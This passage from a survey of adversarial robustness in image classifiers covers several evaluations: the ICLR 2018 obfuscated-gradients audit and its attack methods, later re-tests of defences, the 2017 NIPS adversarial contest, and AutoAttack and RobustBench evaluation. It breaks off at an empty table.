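Critics had examined distillation and saturated networks separately, which left open how common such failures were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined every paper accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed security against white-box attacks without offering a proof. Nine papers qualified, most of them written in 2017. Athalye and colleagues excluded the certified defences of Raghunathan and colleagues and of Sinha and colleagues, as well as ensemble adversarial training, which its designers presented only as protection against attackers without access to the model's weights.

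Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. In one-step adversarial training, the network instead learns the masking during training. The auditors used only the kind of attack each defence was meant to withstand, so a successful attack contradicts the designers' claim.

| Defence | Images | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after the audit | Break |
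|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Complete |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | None given | 5% | Complete |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.005 | Over 60% | 0% | Complete |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | One-step test only | 0% | Complete |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Complete |
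| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Complete |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | ℓ2, 0.005 | 70% to over 95% | 55% | Partial |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 47% | None |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 15% | 15% | None |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is the usual 8/255. The ℓ2 budgets are divided by the number of pixels, so 0.005 on MNIST is an undivided ℓ2 length of about 3.9. For the input transformations, the budget in the audit's text (0.01 by the designers' own measure) differs from the one in its table, but accuracy is 0% in both.

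### Steps without a useful slope

Gradient attacks require every step between the pixels and the scores to have a useful gradient. Some defences process the image before it reaches the network, using a step that has no useful gradient. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five such steps on ImageNet, including JPEG compression, rounding pixels to fewer brightness levels, and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. They attributed the defence's strength to the missing gradients and the randomness in some of the transformations.

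Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered. Their answer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network as it is, but replaces the blocked step with a smooth function when computing gradients. If the step g returns an image close to its input, the simplest replacement is a function that changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

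Here f is the undefended network and x̂ is the current image. The attacker computes an ordinary gradient at the processed image and applies it to the unprocessed one.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and that the true label's lead depends on one pixel as 1.8 − 3g(x), where g is the rounding function. A value of 0.48 rounds to 1/3, which gives a lead of 0.8. Moving the pixel slightly doesn't change the lead, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. With BPDA the gradient is −3, so the attacker raises the pixel to reduce the lead. Three steps of 2/255 bring it to 0.5035, which rounds to 2/3, and the lead falls to −0.2. The total change is 0.024, within the budget of 0.031.

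Without rounding, the classifier in this example would have withstood the attack, because its lead at 0.5035 is still 0.29. Rounding erases most small changes but enlarges any that cross a threshold, here from 0.024 to 0.333. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 9.4% of them are at most 0.031 below one of the three thresholds. Each of those can jump by 1/3, so the average shift across all pixels is still 0.031. Rounding therefore behaves much like no rounding over a whole photograph, which is why the crude replacement works. MNIST is different, because few of its pixels are near a threshold.

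BPDA with this replacement defeated both rounding and JPEG compression. Quilting also involves randomness, so the auditors averaged gradients as well. Against the strongest of Guo's transformations, they made the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label to every image. Guo and colleagues told the auditors that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact quilting process, which is a weaker claim than white-box security.

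#### Thermometer encoding

Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. PGD can't take small steps on ones and zeros, so Buckman et al. designed their own attack for encoded images and used it for adversarial training too. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier defence.

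Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp when computing gradients. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, whereas Buckman's attack had left 50%. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. The encoded network had been trained against a weak attack and was robust only to that attack.

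The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was weaker than it should have been. It left the encoded network with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary PGD-trained network had reduced accuracy to 67%.

For the smooth replacement to work, the attacker must use it only for the gradient. When the auditors also used it in the forward calculation, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

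### Defences that rely on chance

Other defences make random choices each time they classify an image. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some units at random in every layer, with probabilities that depend on the size of their outputs, and scales up the rest, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step.

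The remedy is to attack the average network, a method known as Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is a random choice made by the defence, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

To attack activation pruning, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step. If each gradient is a common direction plus independent noise, averaging ten reduces the noise to about a third. They also had to fix a calculation that divided by numbers close to zero. The attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

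The other purely random defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers attacked a fixed set of 21 and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". But an attacker only needs to draw a few new combinations at every step, just as ordinary training uses a small random batch of images instead of the whole collection. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even when the auditors counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

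A randomised defence can classify an attacked image correctly by chance, so its measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Under the same ten-out-of-ten rule, activation pruning kept slightly under 10% accuracy at the larger budget instead of 0%, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

### Very deep computation

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN try to move an image back towards the kind of images the network was trained on. PixelDefend uses a model that estimates how likely an image is, and adjusts the pixels within a set distance to make the image more likely. Defense-GAN uses a generator that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic digit. It searches for the z whose digit is closest to the input, and classifies that digit instead.

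Both searches take many steps. Backpropagating through all of them is like backpropagating through a very deep network, and the gradients vanish or explode. The PixelDefend paper described an end-to-end attack as impractical for this reason. But PixelDefend's output is close to its input, so BPDA can avoid backpropagating through the search, and this attack reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network did not make it more robust.

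For Defense-GAN the auditors changed the variable being searched, which they call reparameterisation. Instead of looking for a damaging image and then working out what the defence does to it, they looked directly among the images that G can produce:

$$\min_z\;\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z))$$

A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return any image made by G unchanged, so an attack on it has to pass the gradient through G only once. The attack searches the images G can make for one with a low loss ℓ, which is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer. This search succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended network.

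Yet these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imprecise and often settles on a slightly different digit, which removes the attacker's change. The auditors then resorted to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. That figure somewhat overstates the damage, because the changes were up to 4.0 long, nearly three times the length needed to fool an undefended network. Defense-GAN therefore did better in the audit than the other six, but only because of its imprecise search, which its designers had not intended as a defence. The idea behind it fails completely, and a better attack might get around the protection that remains.

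### The detector

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed inside the network. Ma and colleagues proposed using it to detect adversarial examples. They found that adversarial examples score higher than clean images and trained a detector on the scores. An attack designed to fool the network and lower the score at the same time never succeeded, even with no limit on how far it could change the image.

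Athalye and colleagues ignored the score and made adversarial examples that the undefended network misclassified with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of the real clean images, so it could hardly tell the two apart.

Ma and colleagues told the auditors that they had not meant the method as a defence. Leaving it out would change the count from seven of nine to six of eight.

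Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten detection methods from seven papers in a larger test, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Five of the methods added no robustness.

### The two defences that held

Both defences that survived use adversarial training. The auditors could not push the accuracy of PGD training below the level Mądry and colleagues had reported, and they found no sign of obfuscated gradients. They cautioned that others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other norms.

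The audit's result is good evidence that the original tests were sound, but it does not measure how robust the network is. The audit's 47% is slightly higher than the 45.8% Mądry's own team had reported, so the auditors' attack was, if anything, a little weaker. Later attacks lowered the figure to about 44%.

Cascade adversarial training is an even clearer example of a defence that survived the audit without being robust. Na and colleagues had already attacked their own network with the Carlini and Wagner method and reported that the attack succeeded on most images, so the auditors had nothing left to refute. At the same budget, cascade training keeps 15% accuracy, while PGD training keeps over 70%.

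### Attacks that need no gradients

BPDA requires the attacker to choose a good replacement for the blocked step. Uesato and colleagues, working independently at DeepMind, avoided the problem with an older optimisation method called SPSA, which only needs to run the network. It nudges all the pixels at once in a random pattern v of +1s and −1s, then in the opposite pattern, and compares the results:

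$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+hv)-f(x-hv)}{2h}\,v$$

The attacker averages this estimate over many random patterns and takes a step. In the rounding example, a nudge of h = 0.03 in each direction gives leads of −0.2 and 0.8, so the estimated slope is −16.7, which has the correct sign. The method works there because the nudge is large enough to cross a threshold, whereas a true gradient measures only an infinitely small change.

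Uesato and colleagues tested several of the same defences. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%, almost the same as the 9% from BPDA. It also reduced the accuracy of JPEG compression on ImageNet from 15% to 0%, at a budget of 2/255. For random resizing and padding, they used averaged gradients, as the ICLR audit did, and accuracy fell from 36% to about 1% at the same budget. Two teams with separate code and partly different methods reached the same conclusion about all three defences, which makes an error in the audit unlikely.

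They also named the problem obscurity, defined as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a given attack achieves. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, but a designer can still ask whether an attack would find adversarial examples if they existed, which is often an easier question than whether they exist. For instance, there is no particular reason to expect an attack computed on the undefended network to find the weak points of a network with extra processing in front.

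SPSA also gives some reassurance about PGD training. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. If the network's gradients were misleading, SPSA, which does not use them, should have done better. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check on a later network, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The check takes a lot of computation, since SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack, and SPSA could fail only because the attacker stopped too soon.

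### Warning signs, and a defence that passed them

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest obfuscated or masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones.
- Transfer attacks, or others that use no gradients, succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
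- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Several of the nine papers contained such results, which had gone unrecognised. Thermometer encoding was weaker against transferred examples than against the white-box attack. Unlimited attacks failed on most images against Defense-GAN and on every image against the dimensionality detector.

Any one of the five warning signs shows that the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist, but the attack may still be missing them when none of the signs appears. The auditors also cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass.

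*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) offers Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside the network, learns how much to add, and trains the network adversarially. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with and without the noise and attacked them, first using plain ten-step PGD and then averaging each gradient over repeated runs.

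| Network and budget | No noise, plain PGD | Noise, plain PGD | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, was tested on 100 of the ImageNet classes, and DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000. At 4/255, the noise seemed to make ResNet-50 almost ten points more accurate under attack. When the attack used averaged gradients, ResNet-50 with noise was more than six points less accurate than without it.

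Popovic and colleagues rely on the designers' report for the checklist and do not show all five tests on their own networks, so their counterexample is not quite conclusive. They do confirm that PGD beat FGSM throughout, as it should. Their recommendation to add averaged gradients to the checklist is sensible for random defences, though they admit that this may still miss some cases.

### Thirteen later defences

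After the audit, more designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They also re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and bypassed all of them. The table gives six of the results on CIFAR-10.

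| Defence | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

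The last three defences kept a fair amount of accuracy, but they all include adversarially trained networks. Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the predictions. Its underlying network scored 42.5% without blending, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills them in again, scored below the 40% or more that the same kind of network reaches with adversarial training alone. Asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses a separate detector for each class, also scored below ordinary PGD training.

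k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers chose this because it makes the network's output jump unpredictably and so ruins the gradients. The re-test averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

Some of the defences took little ingenuity to break. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, and its original evaluation used an attack of ten small PGD steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original succeeded on the remaining images.

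In other cases, designers had copied the 2018 techniques without fitting them to the new defence. ME-Net's designers used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions. When the re-test averaged over 40 gradients, the accuracy of the version without adversarial training fell from 35% to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that BPDA works only when the blocked step is already close to something smooth. They argue that, for any given attack, one can build a defence that stops it without being robust. A fixed set of attacks, including the ones that broke earlier defences, can therefore serve only as a preliminary check.

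Their claim that nearly all the thirteen had faced adaptive attacks seems generous, since by their own account three of the papers contained no such analysis. The evidence for the breaks themselves is strong. Every team had supplied its code, so there is no doubt about whether the attacks were run on faithful copies, as there was with the attack on saturated networks. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences also confirmed the results.

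### How far the count can be generalised

Seven of the nine defences had obfuscated gradients, but that share is not a failure rate for all defences. The ICLR audit covered one kind of claim at one conference in one year. Reviewers had accepted all nine papers, which may have favoured careful work but may also have favoured surprising results. Even if the nine were a random sample of similar defences, the 95% confidence interval for the true share with obfuscated gradients would run from 40% to 97%.

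The three studies selected defences differently. Athalye and colleagues included every paper that met their criteria, so they could not have chosen only easy targets. Uesato and colleagues picked defences they suspected of hiding adversarial examples, except for PGD training, so their success rate is weak evidence about defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They reported all thirteen results, but their papers were not a random sample either, because they were chosen for variety.

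The auditors may also have tested the defences with uneven effort. A team can stop attacking a defence once one attack succeeds, but it has no comparable stopping point when the defence holds. The audit describes new attacks on the seven defences in detail but only standard ones on PGD training, which owes much of its reputation to the years of outside attacks that followed.

The audit did not test most of the earlier defences, including Parseval networks, gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training. The result for thermometer encoding is not evidence about their gradients, so the case against each of them has to be based on attacks on that defence.

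## The 2017 public contest between attacks and defences

Researchers who test their own defence also choose the attacks. In 2017 Google Brain ran a contest that removed this choice. Independent teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The contest was part of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and drew more than 100 teams. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the contest as less conclusive than a proof but much closer to real security conditions than a designer's own tests.

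### Rules and scoring

The contest had three tracks. An untargeted attack had to make classifiers give any wrong label, a targeted attack had to make them give a label chosen by the organisers, and a defence had to classify the altered images correctly. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran in isolation, so attacks could not query the defences and attacking teams did not know which ones they would face. Three practice rounds in August and September came before the final deadline of 1 October.

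The organisers collected new images that fitted ImageNet's classes, released 1,000 for practice and kept 5,000 secret for the final. These images were easier to classify than ImageNet's own test images. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the organisers' baseline defence correctly classified 97.9% of the new images when they were unaltered, compared with 79.8% of ImageNet's test images.

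For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 at random and passed it to the attack. They clipped any larger change back to the budget. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

The score of a defence d was its average accuracy over all attacks:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

Here A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, a(I_k) is the version of image k that attack a produced, and y_k is the true label. The bracket is 1 if the defence classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise. Teams submitted 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks, but the rules excluded any that failed to process every image. The published point totals imply that 145 attacks were included.

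Each attack therefore accounted for only 1/145 of the score, and a defence that failed completely against one of them lost at most 0.7 points. Many of the attacks were also weak. Plain FGSM, a single-step attack that the organisers supplied as a baseline, came 44th in the untargeted track, ahead of about half of the entries. A team could gain more from a small improvement against the many weak attacks than from fixing a total failure against the strongest attack.

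### Average and worst-case results

After the contest, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most:

$$\min_{a\in A}\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

| Rank | Team | Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | Learned denoisers in front of four networks | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
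| 3 | Anil Thomas | JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | Median filter | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | Random changes to the image | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline | Ensemble adversarial training | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence misclassified almost nine in ten images under its worst attack, and it would still have won if it had done as badly against four more attacks. Rafael Moraes's entry, which changed each image at random before passing it to the baseline network, had the best worst-case accuracy. It classified at least 53.6% of images correctly against every attack in the contest, but came 24th.

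*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that defences built on its method did better in the worst case. It seems doubtful that the method explains this, because two of the four networks behind the winning denoisers had also been trained with it.

Even the worst-case score overstates a defence's robustness, because an attacker can use a different attack for each image. If one attack fools the first half of the images and another fools the second half, accuracy is 50% against each attack but 0% against the two combined. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring defences against the best attack for each image. No entry could score higher by that measure than its figure in the last column of the table.

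### How the leading defences worked

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, trained a network to clean each image before classification. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels. On images attacked at ε = 16/255, it cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016. But the classifier then got only 13.8% of them right, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. The remaining error grew from layer to layer, and by the top of the network it was nearly as large as without the denoiser.

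They therefore trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's internal values:

$$L=\|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised image, and f_l is the output of a late layer of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. With the last convolutional layer as f_l, accuracy on the same attacked images rose to 67.4%. The denoised images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were. The denoiser removed part of the attacker's change but also added a helpful perturbation. For the contest, the team trained a denoiser for each of four classifiers, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the classifiers' scores.

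The second-placed team relied on the fact that multi-step perturbations depend on exact pixel positions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, showed this by adding one row and one column of blank pixels, which leaves four possible positions for the image. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on three of them. An ordinary Inception v3 had 0.8% accuracy at those three and 70.2% at the fourth. FGSM examples at ε = 10/255 were almost as effective at the fourth position, where accuracy was 38.8%, as at the other three, where it was 34.5%.

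Resizing therefore helps mainly against multi-step attacks, so the team put it in front of the baseline network, which had been hardened against one-step attacks. Their contest entry randomly resized and padded each image, sometimes mirrored it, and averaged the predictions from 30 such versions. Averaging makes the outcome less random, so much of the protection probably came from attackers not knowing that the entry resized images.

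The fourth-placed entry suggests the same. It replaced each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 window and passed the result to several adversarially trained networks. Its designer tested it with an attack that was computed on such networks and did not account for the filter. The adversarial images fooled a group of three of these networks every time without the filter, but only 44% of the time with it.

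### The momentum attack

TSAIL also won both attack tracks, with the method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It is a multi-step attack that keeps a running total of its gradients:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The untargeted entry took T = 10 steps. It used μ = 1, so g is the sum of all the gradients so far, each rescaled to the same overall size. Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so the pixel ends where it began. The running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, all positive, so the momentum attack moves the pixel up every time.

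The designers argue that momentum steadies the attack's direction and so keeps it out of small regions of high loss that exist in only one network. At ε = 16/255, adversarial examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images with momentum, 28.2% with one FGSM step and 22.8% with ten steps without momentum. In the contest, the team attacked the weighted average of eight networks' scores.

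TSAIL's winning attack fooled the contest's defences 78.2% of the time on average. Sangxia Huang's entry, which distorted the image's geometry at random while computing gradients, came second with 77.7%. It was much more consistent. Its lowest success rate against any defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winner, whose lowest rate came against TSAIL's own defence. Most of the attacks used to train that defence's denoisers were multi-step attacks on many networks at once, so their training probably included perturbations very similar to those of the winning attack.

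Targeted attacks were far less successful. TSAIL's winning entry produced the chosen label 40.2% of the time, and every targeted attack in the contest failed completely against at least one defence.

### Releasing the baseline between rounds

The organisers' baseline was the Inception-ResNet v2 from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. It won the first practice round against 69 other entries with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. Its designers then published the weights, and it scored 77.3% in the final.

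Anyone could now compute gradients on the baseline. In the momentum paper's tests at ε = 16/255, an attack computed on six other networks fooled the baseline on 23.3% of images. That paper's success rates of about 60% against adversarially trained networks are for a looser ℓ2 budget. In the contest, the baseline was one of the eight networks under attack, and the official success rate against it was 93.0%, even though many batches had smaller budgets.

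Attackers also expected other teams to reuse the baseline. When the budget was below 8/255, TSAIL's targeted attack used only two networks and gave the baseline two thirds of the weight. Most of the top defences in the final did build on this released network. For those entries, the contest mainly tested what a team had put in front of a classifier whose weights everyone knew. Random resizing, mirroring and averaging alone raised the baseline from 77.3% to 92.4%.

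### Later attacks on the leading entries

That advantage disappears once the attacker knows about the denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) took TSAIL's released code and ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. At 4/255, the smallest budget in the contest, accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the classifier give any label they chose. As with Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, the attack needed no special technique. Uesato and colleagues had already broken the same defence at 2/255.

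Liao and colleagues reported robustness to white-box attacks, but they concede in a footnote that these were "oblivious attacks", in which the attacker does not know that the defence exists. Athalye and Carlini reply that security against such an attacker is of no practical use. They argue that even an attacker without the weights should be assumed to know what kind of defence is in place. Mądry's MNIST challenge gave attackers this information, but the contest did not.

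In the ICLR audit, attacks reduced accuracy to 0% when random resizing was used with an ordinary Inception v3. The contest entry used a different network, but multi-step white-box attacks defeat that network too.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a less informed attacker. It rebuilt the top three defences and followed the contest's procedure, but randomly resized and padded the image during the momentum attack. The table gives success rates.

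| Defence | Momentum attack | With random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| iyswim | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Anil Thomas | 46.6% | 64.4% |

The eight networks under attack included the released baseline, which the second-placed team had built on. This attacker therefore had that entry's weights and lacked only its random sizes and positions. The attacker overcame much of the entry's protection just by guessing that it resized images. The guess also helped against the third-placed entry, which used other transformations. The denoisers resisted the attack much better, but the 20.0% figure understates their weakness, since one attack in the original contest had already fooled them on 88% of images.

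### Evidence that only a contest could supply

The rules also favoured defenders by limiting attackers' computing time. Four of the five best untargeted attacks used more than 420 of their 500 seconds per batch, so longer runs might have done better. Athalye and colleagues object to such limits in general, arguing that a defence is no more robust just because it takes longer to attack.

Uesato and colleagues nevertheless accept that defences had made real progress against attackers without access to the model, and they cite the contest as a direct comparison of defences under those conditions. The defenders faced 145 attacks that they had not chosen, from people who were trying to win, on images they had never seen, and this exposed failures that the designers' own tests had missed. In Liao and colleagues' main published experiments, accuracy with the guided denoisers never fell below 65%,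 but in the contest it fell to 11.8%, even though the images were easier and the defence used four networks instead of one.

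## Standard benchmarks and what they show today

The 2017 contest ranked only the defences of that autumn. After it ended, anyone who proposed a network again had to choose and tune their own attacks. Since 2020 researchers have had a common test in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, and a public ranking, RobustBench, that uses it.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to PGD itself. Its user has to pick a step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also gives vanishing gradients when a network is very confident. AutoAttack replaces PGD with two improved versions and adds two attacks that work differently:

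- APGD with cross-entropy is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a new loss runs nine times per image, each time aiming at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between the true label and a chosen wrong one.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and runs the network up to 5,000 times per image.

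APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far, so the search gradually shifts from exploring the allowed range to refining one promising change.

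The new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), deals with overconfident networks. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where z_y is the true label's score, and the denominator is the gap between the highest score and the third highest. Scores of 5, 1 and −1 give −4/6, or −0.67. Multiplying every score by 100, roughly what defensive distillation does, gives −400/600, which is the same. The attack therefore needs no correction for the scale of the scores. It would still fail on saturated sigmoid networks, because there the rounding happens in the inner layers.

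The choice of loss made a large difference to APGD's results. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under APGD with the DLR loss. On another network, the figures were 89.48% and 0.00%. Each of the four attacks failed badly on at least one network, which is the argument for running all four. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it, which is stricter than the contest's rule of averaging over attacks.

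Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers without changing any settings. It found lower accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. The reported accuracy of the remaining network came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of it.

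On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four. It left Mądry's network with 88.56% accuracy, two points lower than under either version of APGD, so the gradients of that network are somewhat misleading even within the ℓ∞ budget used in training. The most robust MNIST network in the test had been trained to make its robustness easy to prove. It kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, and its designers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images were safe from attack.

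### Entry rules and the defences AutoAttack overrates

A fixed attack can't adapt to an unusual defence, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) restricts which networks may enter. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, always give the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation. Entrants must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained weights with the organisers.

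These rules exclude most of the defences that failed the ICLR audit, such as thermometer encoding, random resizing and PixelDefend. The exclusions show only that no standard attack measures the robustness of such defences reliably, not that the defences are useless. For randomised networks, Croce and Hein offer a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step. In their tests, it lowered seven of nine reported accuracies by more than ten points.

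AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some networks that meet all three conditions. A network with the k-Winners Take All activation had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of that drop, a sign that the gradient attacks were missing adversarial examples. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced the accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reach.

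RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks and ranks each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. This has mattered most for components added to already robust networks. Two examples are MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's activations, and the neural ODE entry, which adds a block that solves a differential equation.

| Added component | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, strongest known attack |
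|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a redesigned network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, each addition seemed to raise robust accuracy by one to five points. Attacks that accounted for the addition reduced every network's robust accuracy below that of the network it was built on. For MeanSparse, the attackers used the gradient replacement from the ICLR audit, and for the neural ODE they transferred adversarial examples from the original network. RobustBench's warning covers the neural ODE but neither MeanSparse entry, so a result without a warning may still be too high.

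### PGD training on the current scale

RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These are selected entries as the ranking stood in April 2026:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Lowest known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
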